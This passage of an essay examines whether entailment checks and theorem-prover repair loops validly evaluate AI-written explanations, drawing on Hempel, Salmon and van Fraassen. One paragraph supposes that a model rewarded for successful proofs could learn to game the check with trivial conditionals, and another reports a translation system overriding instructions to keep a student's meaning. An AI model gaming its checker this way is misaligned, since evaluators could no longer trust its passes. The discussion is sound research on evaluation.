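On average, 57.66% of the explanations that annotators had written or assembled as correct were not valid arguments. How serious this is depends on how one judges missing premises. Someone who accepts an explanation with an obvious gap would accept about two-thirds of the explanations.

The study drew 100 examples from each dataset, choosing samples whose verbs closely matched those of the whole collection. But the published percentages are not all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 examples. They match counts out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for each of the other two datasets. If those are the real sample sizes, the margin of error for each dataset's share of valid explanations is about 12 to 14 percentage points. For the three together it is about 8 points, so the finding that most explanations are invalid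 is less certain than it looks. The difference between e-SNLI and QASC is large enough to hold even with these margins of error.

Two researchers in language processing and semantics did the annotation. They both classified 20 of the examples, and they chose the same class 72% of the time on average. One of the study's own examples makes it easy to see why they might disagree. It comes from WorldTree and concerns students who are studying bean plants. Changes in the environment affect all of the listed traits except one, and the correct answer is seed type. The gold explanation contains these facts:

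- A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
- Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired characteristics.
- An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
- A plant is an organism, and a bean plant is a plant.
- "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Most readers would accept this. The first two facts establish that seed type is not an acquired characteristic. But the conclusion is that changes in the environment don't affect seed type, and the third fact only describes what happens to characteristics that *are* acquired. It leaves open whether the environment affects other characteristics too. For any characteristic w, the fact as written is

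w is acquired → the environment affects w

and the argument needs the reverse:

the environment affects w → w is acquired

Valentino and colleagues consider it fair to read the fact in this second way, as though it had included the word "only". Even then there is a gap, because the question is about *changes* in the environment and the facts are about the environment itself. These can come apart: a pay rise can please an employee whose pay does not. The argument therefore also needs the premise

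a change in the environment affects w → the environment affects w

With this addition, the proof works. Suppose a change in the environment affected a bean plant's seed type. Then the environment would affect seed type, so seed type would be an acquired characteristic. But seed type is inherited, and inherited is the opposite of acquired. So no change in the environment affects it.

The experts put this example in the "missing plausible premise" class. Another annotator could reasonably have called it a logical error, because the definition of logical errors includes reversing an if-then statement, as the charitable reading does. The charitable reading makes the argument valid, but it also turns a vague statement into a false one. If the environment affected only acquired characteristics, and these were never inherited, then plant height, which the question treats as affected by the environment,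 could not be inherited. In fact, plant height depends on both genes and growing conditions.

### Automatic proof and repair

Expert annotation is slow and requires training in formal semantics. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated the process with a system called Explanation-Refiner. It combines a language model with a theorem prover called Isabelle:

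1. The language model translates each fact in the explanation into a formal axiom, and translates the background and the answer into a theorem.
2. Isabelle looks for syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and the language model corrects them.
3. The language model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks it.
4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and the error message, and it rewrites the explanation.
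5. The process starts again with the new explanation, for up to ten rounds.

In the violin example, the explanation becomes the axiom "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". The theorem is that if a woman is playing a violin, then a woman is playing an instrument. The formulas represent playing as an event with an agent (the woman) and an object (the violin), which helps preserve the meaning of longer sentences.

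*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presented an improved version, Faithful-Refiner, which analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it and gives the language model more detailed feedback. Both studies tested 100 explanations from each of three datasets. The table shows the share that passed before and after repair, with the experts' 2021 figures for comparison. The 2024 study selected its examples by the same method as the experts.

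| Judge | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o (rerun in 2025) | 31% → 71% | 4% → 26% | 2% → 13% |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |
| Human experts, no repair | 63% | 25% | 39% |

The experts judged 39% of WorldTree explanations valid, but the automatic systems initially passed only 2% to 9%. Poor translation probably accounts for much of this gap. Quan and colleagues found in 2024 that low initial pass rates often came from syntax errors, which prevented Isabelle from finding any proof. When they kept Llama2-70b as the writer of the explanations but had GPT-4 translate them, the share of e-SNLI explanations that the system successfully repaired rose from 7% to 65%. A proof can therefore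 fail because the explanation has a gap or because the model translated it badly.

Translation can also make a bad argument pass. A model might turn "animals such as dogs are mammals" into "all animals are mammals", which makes many proofs easier. Isabelle can't detect this because it isn't given the English sentence. Faithful-Refiner therefore uses a language model to check words like "all" and "some" in the formulas against real-world facts. When the researchers removed this check from the DeepSeek-V3 version, the share of QASC explanations that passed rose from 90% to 93%. But human reviewers found errors of this kind in 35% of the formal translations, 10 percentage points more than with the check.

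More recent studies have found the same problem. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to translate e-SNLI arguments for Isabelle and repair the results. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final files, but only 63.3% were both accepted by Isabelle and judged faithful to the source by a language model. That judge agreed with human annotators only 70.2% of the time on e-SNLI, so the 63.3% figure is approximate. On a smaller set that people checked by hand, repair corrected 16% of the translations but spoiled another 8% that had been right. In one case, it added the premise that an individual was human, which was not in the source.

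Mathematics has harder versions of this difficulty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One formal version omits the condition that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true and has nothing to do with maximums. Current translation systems accept both as valid outputs, along with the correct version.

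*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs, step by step, into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or about 2%, and 22 of 117 incorrect steps, or about 19%. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and then multiplied two matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean couldn't process the faulty statement, so the translation program fixed it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Translation could remove an error from an explanation in the same way, before the prover checks it.

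Faithfulness is hard to measure automatically. Faithful-Refiner translated the formulas back into English and measured their similarity to the original sentences. Average similarity was about 0.79 for e-SNLI, 0.78 for QASC and 0.60 for WorldTree, where 1 is a perfect match. But replacing "some" with "all" can ruin an argument while barely changing a sentence's similarity to the original.

After repair, the pass rate describes the revised explanation, not the original one. In an e-SNLI example from PEIRCE, which includes the same repair loop, the premise is that an infant is in a crib and crying, and the hypothesis is that a baby is unhappy. The original explanation is that a crying infant can be assumed to be unhappy. Isabelle couldn't complete the proof until the language model added that an infant is a type of baby. This closes a real gap in the logic, but few readers would have noticed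 it or wanted it filled.

In another example, from medicine, the statement to be explained is that BRCA2 is a human protein involved in repairing double-strand DNA breaks through homologous recombination. The original explanation stated that BRCA2 is involved in homologous recombination and described how that process repairs such breaks. One change made to fix the explanation was a new sentence stating that BRCA2's involvement in the process contributes directly to repairing double-strand breaks. This sentence nearly restates the conclusion, so it helps Isabelle finish the proof but gives a doctor no new information.

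Repair can also remove the useful part of an explanation. When Faithful-Refiner finds a proof, it keeps only the facts used in the proof. If an explanation of the warm sticks contained both the friction facts and the bare generalisation about sticks, the system could delete the friction facts, because the shortest proof doesn't use them.

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) adapts the cycle of translation, syntax repair and proof to check inferences about what AI agents intend, rather than explanations of answers. The same translation errors could affect its results.

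### Valid arguments for wrong answers

Any argument becomes valid if someone adds the premise "if the background is true, then the answer is true". Logicians call this form of reasoning modus ponens:

- p
- if p, then h
- therefore, h

Any statement p entails any conclusion h once the premise "if p, then h" is added. From "someone rubbed these sticks together" and "if someone rubbed these sticks together, they will turn to gold", it follows that the sticks will turn to gold. An entailment check doesn't test whether the second premise is true, and even a true premise of this form may explain nothing.

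Human annotators write explanations like this too. In an e-SNLI example that the 2021 study uses to illustrate its method, the premise is that a man leans over a pickup truck, the conclusion is that he is touching it, and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. A reader who doubted the conclusion would have the same doubt about the explanation, since someone can lean over a truck without touching it. Yet under the study's definitions, an argument of this form is in the best class, "valid and non-redundant", because the conclusion depends on both the premise and the explanation.

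Contradictory premises also make any conclusion follow, because no situation can make all of them true. Faithful-Refiner tests for this by replacing the conclusion with "false" and trying to prove it in Isabelle. If the proof succeeds, the axioms contradict each other and the system tries to fix them. No similar test works for the trivial conditional, which may be consistent and even true.

So far, models don't seem to have used such tricks often. Dalal and colleagues found that about 2% of generated explanations merely restated the problem, either by using a single step or by introducing no new concepts. In the 2024 study of Explanation-Refiner, human reviewers found no trivial repairs in e-SNLI and relatively few elsewhere, though WorldTree had more. But nobody had trained these models to pass the check. PEIRCE's developers plan to use its feedback for training, and a model rewarded for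 every successful proof could learn to produce trivial conditionals.

A writer could easily get around a rule against trivial conditionals by inserting extra steps between the premise and the conclusion. In GPT-4o's explanation of how the chased bird caught a worm, for example, the bird becomes startled, stops looking for food, happens upon a worm anyway and eats it. The chain is valid because each sentence is an if-then statement that leads to the next, but it is a bad answer to the question of what effect the chase had.

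Dalal and colleagues measured how well validity separates good answers from bad ones. They used questions from two datasets, COPA and E-CARE, that give an event and ask which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 wrote an explanation for each option. GPT-3.5 then translated the explanations into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver searched for a proof. The solver could match words with similar meanings, which made it less strict than Isabelle. An explanation counted as "consistent" if the solver found a proof.

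The models produced consistent explanations for right and wrong answers at similar rates. Choosing an answer by consistency alone was correct 51% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. IBE-Eval's other criteria, such as simplicity, did better in most cases.

The design made this outcome more likely, because the models were instructed to write a logical proof for each option, including the wrong one. The experiment therefore partly measured how well they followed instructions. But an evaluator who compares explanations of rival answers will often face the same situation. A skilled writer can make a valid case for almost anything by choosing the premises, and models have become much more skilled since GPT-3.5.

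There is also evidence from newer models that were trying to answer correctly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in two versions, one with an irrelevant passage and one without. Another model, Grok 4.3, judged whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning matched a reference solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown. The table gives the results when the prompt asked for a full explanation.

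| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The irrelevant passage caused many more mistakes but hardly affected whether the answers followed from the reasoning. With the passage, 50.9% of answers were wrong, but only 15.4% of answers didn't follow from the reasoning given. So in at least 35.5% of all responses, or about 70% of those with wrong answers, the wrong answer followed from the reasoning, and an entailment check would have passed it.

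Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy by 11 points, compared with 14 for models without a reasoning mode. The difference between these drops was too small to distinguish from chance. The judgements came from Grok, a language model, not from a formal proof, though a second model agreed with Grok on 97.6% of the responses it rechecked. Akimitsu concludes that detecting such errors requires something outside the response, such as an answer key or an independent solver.

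### What a failed proof can reveal

The best defence of entailment checks is that they find problems that fluent writing hides. One QASC question asks what group of animals chordates belong to, and the answer marked correct is vertebrates. The explanation says that chordates have a closed circulatory system and that vertebrates do too. It sounds like a textbook, but it has the same form as the argument about roses and cats, and the experts classed it as a logical error. The answer is also wrong, because biologists classify vertebrates as a group within the chordates. This explanation would still get a perfect overlap score, because it is the gold explanation.

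Trying to build a proof also shows where an explanation has a gap. In one Faithful-Refiner example, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation is only that they are at the park. Isabelle could prove that there is a man and a woman, but not that there are people outside. The missing premises are that men and women are people and that someone at a park is outdoors. The first is indisputable, but the second could be false for someone in the park's café. Adding such an assumption to the explanation lets a reader consider whether it is true.

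Repairs can expose factual errors. In the 2024 study, about 2% of the repaired QASC explanations contained a false statement. One was that all tetrapods, by definition, have four limbs, which is wrong because snakes are tetrapods. The proof required a rule without exceptions, and once the model wrote it down, a human reviewer could see the exception. A vaguer explanation might have relied on the same false belief without stating it.

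These benefits come mainly from the details of the failure, which a pass rate leaves out. Quan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by telling GPT-4o only whether a proof had succeeded, not which step had failed. The share of WorldTree explanations that passed after repair fell from 56% to 17%.

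## Why a valid argument can predict without explaining

Philosophers of science once defined explanation in nearly the same way that an entailment check scores it. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include a law of nature. Philosophers now call this the deductive-nomological (D-N) model. Critics soon found arguments that meet its conditions but explain nothing, and Valentino and Freitas use two of these arguments to criticize entailment scores.

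### Deduction from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then climbs. As an argument, the explanation runs:

- The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- Someone puts it into hot water.
- Law: glass and mercury expand when heated, and mercury expands much more.
- Law: glass conducts heat slowly.
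- Therefore, the mercury first drops and then rises.

The glass warms first, so the tube gets bigger and the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass and rises. Someone who mentioned only the expansion of mercury could derive the rise but not the drop, so requiring a derivation of both reveals that facts about the glass are missing.

The model sets four conditions:

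1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The explanans is true.

An entailment check tests only the first condition, so an argument that meets all four without explaining anything also passes the check. The other three conditions rule out some of the bad arguments that entailment allows. For example, the premise "if someone rubbed these sticks together, they will turn to gold" is false, and it isn't a law because it concerns two particular sticks. Rewording such a premise to sound general may not help. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), imagines explaining Hitler's invasion of Russia by the rule that anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, would decide to invade. That rule applies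 only to Hitler, so it just restates his decision.

A law also has to be more than a generalisation that happens to be true. Hempel's example is a school board whose members are all bald. Membership doesn't explain why one of them is bald, and a man with a full head of hair wouldn't lose it by joining. A gas law, however, does tell us that the gas in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. Hempel considered support for such "what if" claims a sign of a law, but he couldn't turn it into a satisfactory definition. Wesley Salmon, one of the main critics of Hempel's model, described this in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) as one of the model's most vexing problems.

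The generalisation that sticks always get warm when someone rubs them together seems to meet all four conditions. A defender of the model could accept this but say that the generalisation explains a little and friction explains more. Hempel and Oppenheim allow a more general law to explain a narrower one. The sticks are therefore a weak counterexample. A stronger one would be an argument that meets all four conditions but explains nothing.

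### High probability instead of proof

Many scientific generalisations hold only most of the time. To cover them, Hempel added the inductive-statistical, or I-S, model. His example is a patient called John Jones:

- Jones had a severe streptococcal infection and received large doses of penicillin.
- The probability of recovery from such an infection with this treatment is close to 1.
- Jones recovered (the premises make this practically certain).

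The conclusion doesn't follow logically, because Jones could have been one of the few patients who don't recover. A theorem prover would reject the argument, but an NLI classifier trained on everyday judgements might well accept it. Choosing between a prover and a classifier therefore partly means choosing between Hempel's two models.

"Practically certain" describes how strongly these particular premises support the conclusion. If Jones's infection resisted penicillin, adding that fact to the premises would make his recovery much less likely. A new premise can therefore undo an I-S argument's support for its conclusion, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added.

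### Explanation as prediction after the fact

In both models, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same structure. The same argument is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after we know that the mercury dropped, and a prediction if someone derives the drop beforehand. Critics call this the symmetry thesis. It led Hempel and Oppenheim to regard many everyday explanations as incomplete, such as "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed", which would not have allowed anyone to predict the accident.

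By 1965 Hempel had divided the thesis into two claims:

- Every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel defended the first but left the second open, partly because of measles. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, known as Koplik spots, appear before the other symptoms. If the other symptoms always follow, a doctor who sees the spots can deduce that a fever is coming, but the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel suggested that the generalisation might not be a true law, since a small local dose of the virus might produce spots without the full disease, but he didn't claim that this settled the matter.

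*On the Nature of Explanation*, the 2024 journal version of Valentino and Freitas's paper, attributes to Hempel the view that explanations and predictions share "exactly the same logical and functional structure". The 2022 preprint had only "logical". Adding "functional" makes the description less accurate, because Hempel wrote that an explanation's purpose is not to give grounds for believing that the event happened. Valentino and Freitas are also closer to Hempel than their survey suggests. They reject the claim he left open, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation, but they treat predictive power as necessary for explanation, which is close to the claim he defended.

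### The flagpole and the pills

Suppose the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole on level ground is 10 metres tall. If h is the pole's height, s the length of its shadow and θ the sun's angle, then s = h ÷ tan θ, and the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. The explanation is:

- The sun is 30 degrees above the horizon.
- The flagpole is 10 metres tall.
- Law: light travels in straight lines, so s = h ÷ tan θ.
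- Therefore, the shadow is 17.3 metres long.

The same law works in reverse:

- The sun is 30 degrees above the horizon.
- The shadow is 17.3 metres long.
- Law: light travels in straight lines, so h = s × tan θ.
- Therefore, the flagpole is 10 metres tall.

Both arguments meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the second doesn't explain the pole's height, because the pole produces the shadow and not the other way around.

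Hempel knew of a similar case. A pendulum's length lets us calculate its period, the time each swing takes, and the period lets us calculate the length. Yet people say that the length explains the period and not the reverse. The usual reason given is that we can change the length at will and so control the period. Hempel was unconvinced, because we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. But his reply seems to support the usual reason, since we can change the period of a pendulum that stays in one place only by changing its length, whereas we can change the length without first changing the period.

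Salmon's example concerns a different fault, irrelevance:

- John Jones is a man.
- He takes birth control pills regularly.
- Law: men who take birth control pills regularly do not get pregnant.
- Therefore, John Jones does not get pregnant.

The premises could all be true, and the conclusion follows. The generalisation also supports "what if" claims, since another man who took the pills would not get pregnant either. But the pills are not the reason a man doesn't get pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a similar case, in which someone says that salt dissolved because a witch had put a spell on it and all salt under that spell dissolves in water.

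### What the two metrics detect

The table shows how these arguments score on the usual metrics. The last row is the pill example with the law about men who take pills replaced by the law that men do not get pregnant. For F1, each argument has three facts, and the gold explanation gives the real reason. For Jones, the gold facts are that he is a man and that men do not get pregnant. For the height of the pole, they might be that the town ordered a 10-metre pole and that the manufacturer made it to order.

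| Argument | Entailment check | Premises the proof doesn't need | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the pole to the shadow | Pass | None | 1.0 |
| From the shadow to the pole | Pass | None | 0 |
| Pills, with the law about men who take them | Pass | None | 0.4 |
| Pills, with the law that men do not get pregnant | Pass | The pills | 0.8 |

All four arguments pass the entailment check. Checking for unneeded premises helps only in the last row. In Salmon's original version, the law applies only to men who take the pills, so the proof needs the premise that Jones takes them, even though the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't become pregnant. Under the scheme that experts used for WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI in 2021, his argument would be "valid and non-redundant", the best class.

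Supporting-fact overlap does better here, but only because the annotators have already worked out the right explanation. If they had followed WorldTree's instructions and described the reasoning that leads to the answer, they might have written the shadow argument as the gold explanation for the pole's height, and that argument would then score 1.0. This can happen, since the gold explanation for the petrified palms also goes from an effect to its cause.

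The score of 0.8 in the last row is also hard to interpret. A system that returned both gold facts and added that men have no womb would also get 0.8, though that fact improves the explanation and the one about the pills makes it worse. F1 penalizes an extra fact equally whether it is useful, harmless or misleading.

### Statistical relevance

Salmon's first remedy for irrelevance was to ask whether a factor makes a difference to the probability of the outcome. In a population A, factor C is statistically relevant to outcome B if

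P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The left side is the probability of B among members of A that have C, and the right side is its probability in A as a whole. For men, the pills fail the test:

P(pregnant | man who takes the pills) = P(pregnant | man) = 0

For women, the two probabilities differ, so the pills can help explain why a woman did not get pregnant. Jones's sex also passes the test, because among people who take the pills, being a man lowers the probability of pregnancy to zero.

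This finds the fault that the entailment check missed. Unlike that check, it requires information about how often people with and without the factor have the outcome, which an evaluator can't get from the text of an explanation.

In Salmon's model, a full explanation divides the population into groups using every factor that affects the probability of the outcome. It then gives the probability for each group and identifies the individual's group. Strep patients, for example, might be divided into those who received penicillin and don't have a resistant strain, and everyone else.

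The test still fails to identify causes, partly because relevance is symmetric. If a tall pole makes a long shadow more probable, then a long shadow makes a tall pole more probable, so the formula can't distinguish the two flagpole arguments.

A common cause creates a further problem. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use the example of a falling barometer and an approaching storm. Low air pressure leads to both, and the barometer does not cause the storm. Suppose that in 100 days:

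- The pressure is low on 20 days, and there are storms on 12 of them and on no other days.
- The barometer falls on 15 of the 20 low-pressure days, including 9 of the 12 with storms.
- The barometer also falls on 5 other days because it is faulty.

Storms occur on 12% of all days but on 45% of days when the barometer falls (9 of 20), so the barometer is statistically relevant to storms. Among low-pressure days, however, the chance of a storm is 60% whether the barometer falls (9 of 15) or not (3 of 5). Salmon's model can therefore drop the barometer once it includes pressure.

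But the same counts fit a different story, in which a falling barometer lowers the air pressure and the low pressure brings storms. In that story, the barometer would be part of the explanation. Both stories imply the same probabilities, so counting more cases can't distinguish them. Pushing the needle down by hand would rule out the story in which the barometer causes storms, because no storm would follow. Salmon gave up on a purely statistical account and later required an explanation to trace the causes of the event.

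Posner and colleagues use these old examples to argue that AI models built for prediction are poorly suited to scientific discovery. They cite experiments in which models accurately predicted the paths of planets but had not learned Newton's mechanics. Their argument is about what a model has learned, but the flagpole example shows that what a model writes can have the same problem, because a correct derivation may leave out what produced the result.

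### From the counterexamples to evaluation

Valentino and Freitas's argument has roughly these steps:

1. An entailment check passes an explanation if the explanandum follows from the explanans.
2. In some arguments, such as those about the shadow and the pills, the conclusion follows but the premises do not explain it.
3. Therefore, an entailment check cannot distinguish an argument that explains from one that only predicts.
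4. The main function of an explanation is unification, which it achieves through abstraction, and explanations typically cite causes and mechanisms.
5. An evaluation should test whether explanations perform their function.
6. Therefore, evaluations should test for these features and not only for entailment.

The fifth step is implicit in the paper, but the conclusion needs it.

The argument is sound as far as step 3. One clear counterexample is enough to prove that passing the check doesn't guarantee an explanation, and there are several. How much this matters in practice depends on how often models write such arguments, which we can't learn from the counterexamples. If only one explanation in a thousand were like the pill argument, entailment scores might still rank models correctly.

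An argument can contain no probabilities and still predict without explaining, as the flagpole and pill arguments do. Valentino and Freitas report that only 8% of 50 explanations from a biology textbook contained statements about probability or statistical relevance. They take this to reinforce the difference between explaining and predicting, but the absence of such statements doesn't show that a text explains.

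Step 4 doesn't follow from the counterexamples. They show that explanation requires something besides deduction, but philosophers disagree about what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is to keep Hempel's requirement and add another condition, as Philip Kitcher did with unification. A more radical response is that Hempel misunderstood the purpose of explanation, so his requirement isn't necessary. Salmon thought both counterexamples fail to explain because they don't cite causes. Valentino and Freitas describe unification and causes as complementary. Posner and colleagues also want to combine the two, but acknowledge that no single account has won general acceptance.

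The journal version softens more than the claim about causes. It also alters the passage on evaluation:

| | 2022 preprint | 2024 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics criticised | Entailment or supporting facts | Entailment |
| Role of unification | The "main function" of an explanation | Part of the function, though the conclusion still calls it the main one |
| Proposed tests | Abstraction, unifying causal mechanisms, high-level regularities | Several metrics covering "diverse linguistic and logical features" |

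The newer wording is easier to defend because it no longer depends on unification being more important than everything else, and the counterexamples do support using more than one metric. But it also gives evaluators less guidance, since "diverse features" could include almost anything. The journal version cites IBE-Eval as an example of such a metric. IBE-Eval already combines consistency with criteria such as simplicity.

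Dropping "supporting facts" from the criticism also makes sense, because measuring overlap with a good gold explanation reveals the fault in the flagpole and pills examples. But the change is incomplete, because the journal version still cites the HotpotQA paper as an example of evaluation by entailment, although HotpotQA scores explanations by overlap.

### Events that nobody could have predicted

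A medical example raises doubts about whether an explanation must be able to predict what it explains. Only syphilis causes the brain disease paresis, but a small percentage of people with syphilis develop it. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that syphilis explains why a particular patient has paresis, even though a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis.

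An entailment check would reject this explanation, because "The patient had syphilis, and syphilis is the only cause of paresis" does not entail that the patient developed paresis. We can validly infer the syphilis from the paresis, just as we can infer the flagpole's height from its shadow. With the flagpole, the inference from cause to effect is also valid, but here it isn't, so the check would accept only the explanation that runs in the wrong direction.

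Hempel replied that having syphilis explains paresis no better than buying a lottery ticket explains winning. He thought the full explanation must include whatever made this patient different from the others. His example was skin cancer after intense ultraviolet radiation. Most people exposed to the radiation don't get cancer, but some are sensitive to it. If we add that this person was sensitive, the cancer follows. Often the only evidence of the sensitivity is the cancer itself, and Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing". He argued that they are still potential predictions, because someone might one day find a separate test for sensitivity.

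This reply works well when there is a hidden difference to find, but less well for events that physicists regard as random. A radon atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.82 days, and on the usual view nothing further distinguishes the atoms that decay in that time from those that don't. One option is to say that physics explains only the probability. That probability can be deduced, but there is then no answer to why this atom decayed and its neighbour didn't.

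Salmon's statistical model allows explanations of improbable events. If penicillin gave patients only a 20% chance of a quick recovery, the treatment could still help to explain why one of them recovered quickly. The formula requires only that the facts change the probability of the explanandum, although Valentino and Freitas summarise the model as requiring facts that increase it. The drawback is that the same facts would also explain why another patient with the same treatment did *not* recover quickly. Salmon accepted this, while acknowledging that many people would find it strange.

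Valentino and Freitas count the ability to explain rare phenomena as an advantage of Salmon's model, but they later conclude that predictive power is necessary. These claims are consistent only if "predictive power" means something much weaker than entailment or high probability, such as making some difference to the phenomenon's probability. Slides from a talk by Valentino (2025) list predictive power as one of several qualities of good explanations, along with simplicity, coherence and generality. Treating it that way would avoid the problem, because a good explanation could lack one of these qualities.

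The entailment check can therefore be wrong in both directions. It passes the pill argument, which explains nothing, and fails the paresis explanation, which most doctors would accept. The second error is most likely in medicine, history and accident investigation, where people often explain events that were improbable beforehand. In those fields, an evaluator who used entailment as a minimum requirement would reject good explanations before applying any other test.

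### Whether direction depends on the question

Bas van Fraassen took a different view of the flagpole, arguing that an explanation answers a why-question and that the context determines what counts as an answer. Context supplies a contrast, because "Why is this conductor warped?" could mean "Why this one and not that one?" or "Why now, when it was straight before?" It also determines what kind of information is relevant, such as the cause of the warping or the purpose of the shape.

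To show that the direction of explanation depends on context too, he told a story about a tower. Someone first explains the length of the tower's shadow by the tower's height. But the builder had chosen that height so that the shadow would have a certain length. In this context, the shadow's length seems to explain the tower's height.

Kitcher and Salmon replied that the *desire* for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, but the shadow doesn't. This seems right. The builder had the desire before the tower existed, and would have built it just as high even if clouds had blocked the sun ever since. The deduction from the shadow, the sun's angle and the laws of light doesn't mention the builder, so it remains a bad explanation of the height even in van Fraassen's story.

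They also objected that van Fraassen places no limits on what can count as relevant. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain when a person died. Van Fraassen could answer that current science doesn't recognise this relation. However, his theory then gives little help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything.

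The entailment check is still inadequate on van Fraassen's view, because it ignores contrast and relevance. His view is more of a problem for step 4, because it implies that no single feature, including unification, makes something an explanation in every context. Even if he was wrong about the tower, evaluators can use his point about contrast. Valentino and Freitas accept that why-questions seem to be contrastive. A gold explanation for "Why is this conductor warped?" would be correct for one contrast and wrong for another, so a dataset should specify the intended contrast.

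### When the question asks for grounds

A surveyor might work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. If a colleague asked, "Why do you say it's 10 metres?", the reversed argument would be a good answer. The pill argument also proves that Jones won't get pregnant, even though it includes an irrelevant fact. As Salmon put it, "irrelevancies [are] harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

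Hempel distinguished questions that ask why something is the case from questions that ask why anyone should believe it. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks, "Why should that be so?" is asking the second kind. Hempel meant his models only for the first kind, and the counterexamples show that the models fail there. The counterexamples therefore give no reason to reject entailment as a standard for answers to the second kind.

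Much of the data researchers use to score explanations, including HotpotQA and the petrified palms example in WorldTree, answers questions of the second kind. *On the Nature of Explanation* itself says that when a model reasons step by step to an answer, its explanation "acts as a justification for the generated output". For such items, checking whether the answer follows is reasonable. Testing for unification or causal mechanisms could even be harmful, because it would penalise a model for citing the palms as evidence of a tropical climate.

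Valentino and Freitas could reply that they are concerned with scientific explanation. That reply would narrow their argument, because they also cite HotpotQA as an example of inadequate evaluation.

Explanations and justifications may not need different standards. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014), a paper on informal logic, notes that nobody denies explaining and justifying are different activities, but people disagree about whether the same set of reasons can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. If it can't, an evaluator doesn't need to know whether a question asks for an explanation or a justification. The paper finds the case for separate standards weak, and says the main question is whether reasons can explain an event without making it more likely than not.

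The flagpole case seems to settle the disagreement, since the argument from the shadow is a good justification but a bad explanation. Hempel's starlight example is a good explanation but a bad justification. Dark lines in a star's spectrum show which wavelengths its atmosphere absorbs. The presence of hydrogen can explain some of these lines, even if the lines are our only evidence of the hydrogen. But using the hydrogen to argue that the lines exist would then be circular, because we would have to know about the lines before we could accept the premise about hydrogen. An entailment check passes the argument whether it is used to explain the lines or to justify believing in them.

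Entailment is therefore not a complete test of justification either. The premises must also be true, and the reader must have some reason to accept them before accepting the conclusion. But existing methods come closer to checking these requirements than to checking unification. For instance, a system could check each premise against a reliable source and then test whether the premises entail the answer.

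A simpler defence of entailment scores is that they may be meant to measure only validity. The 2021 study of human-written explanations, which Valentino and Freitas wrote with a third author, examined whether those explanations represent valid logical arguments. Its results are just as useful if validity isn't enough for explanation. The preprint says only that evaluators shouldn't judge explanations "exclusively" by entailment, so the two papers don't conflict. It is a mistake, however, to conclude that one model explains better than another because it has a higher pass rate.

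To avoid that mistake, an evaluator has to know which kind of answer each question calls for, and the wording often doesn't show it. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* notes that words such as "because", "since" and "therefore" appear in both explanations and justifications. The surveyor might naturally say "The flagpole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long", and a program that scored only that sentence could not tell whether the surveyor was giving a cause or justifying a measurement.

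## Scoring an explanation by what it lets someone predict

As the flagpole case shows, someone can predict a fact about the world without being able to explain it. Prediction is a better test for explanations of a model's behaviour. An auditor can't look up the true reason a model rejected a loan application, but can run the model again. If the stated reason was the applicant's low income, the model should approve a similar applicant with a higher income, and the auditor can test that with one more run.

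Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions, and they base their test of faithfulness on this. Because the test concerns only the model's behaviour, an explanation could pass by correctly describing which facts about applicants change the decision and still be wrong about the computation inside the model.

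### Measuring the gain

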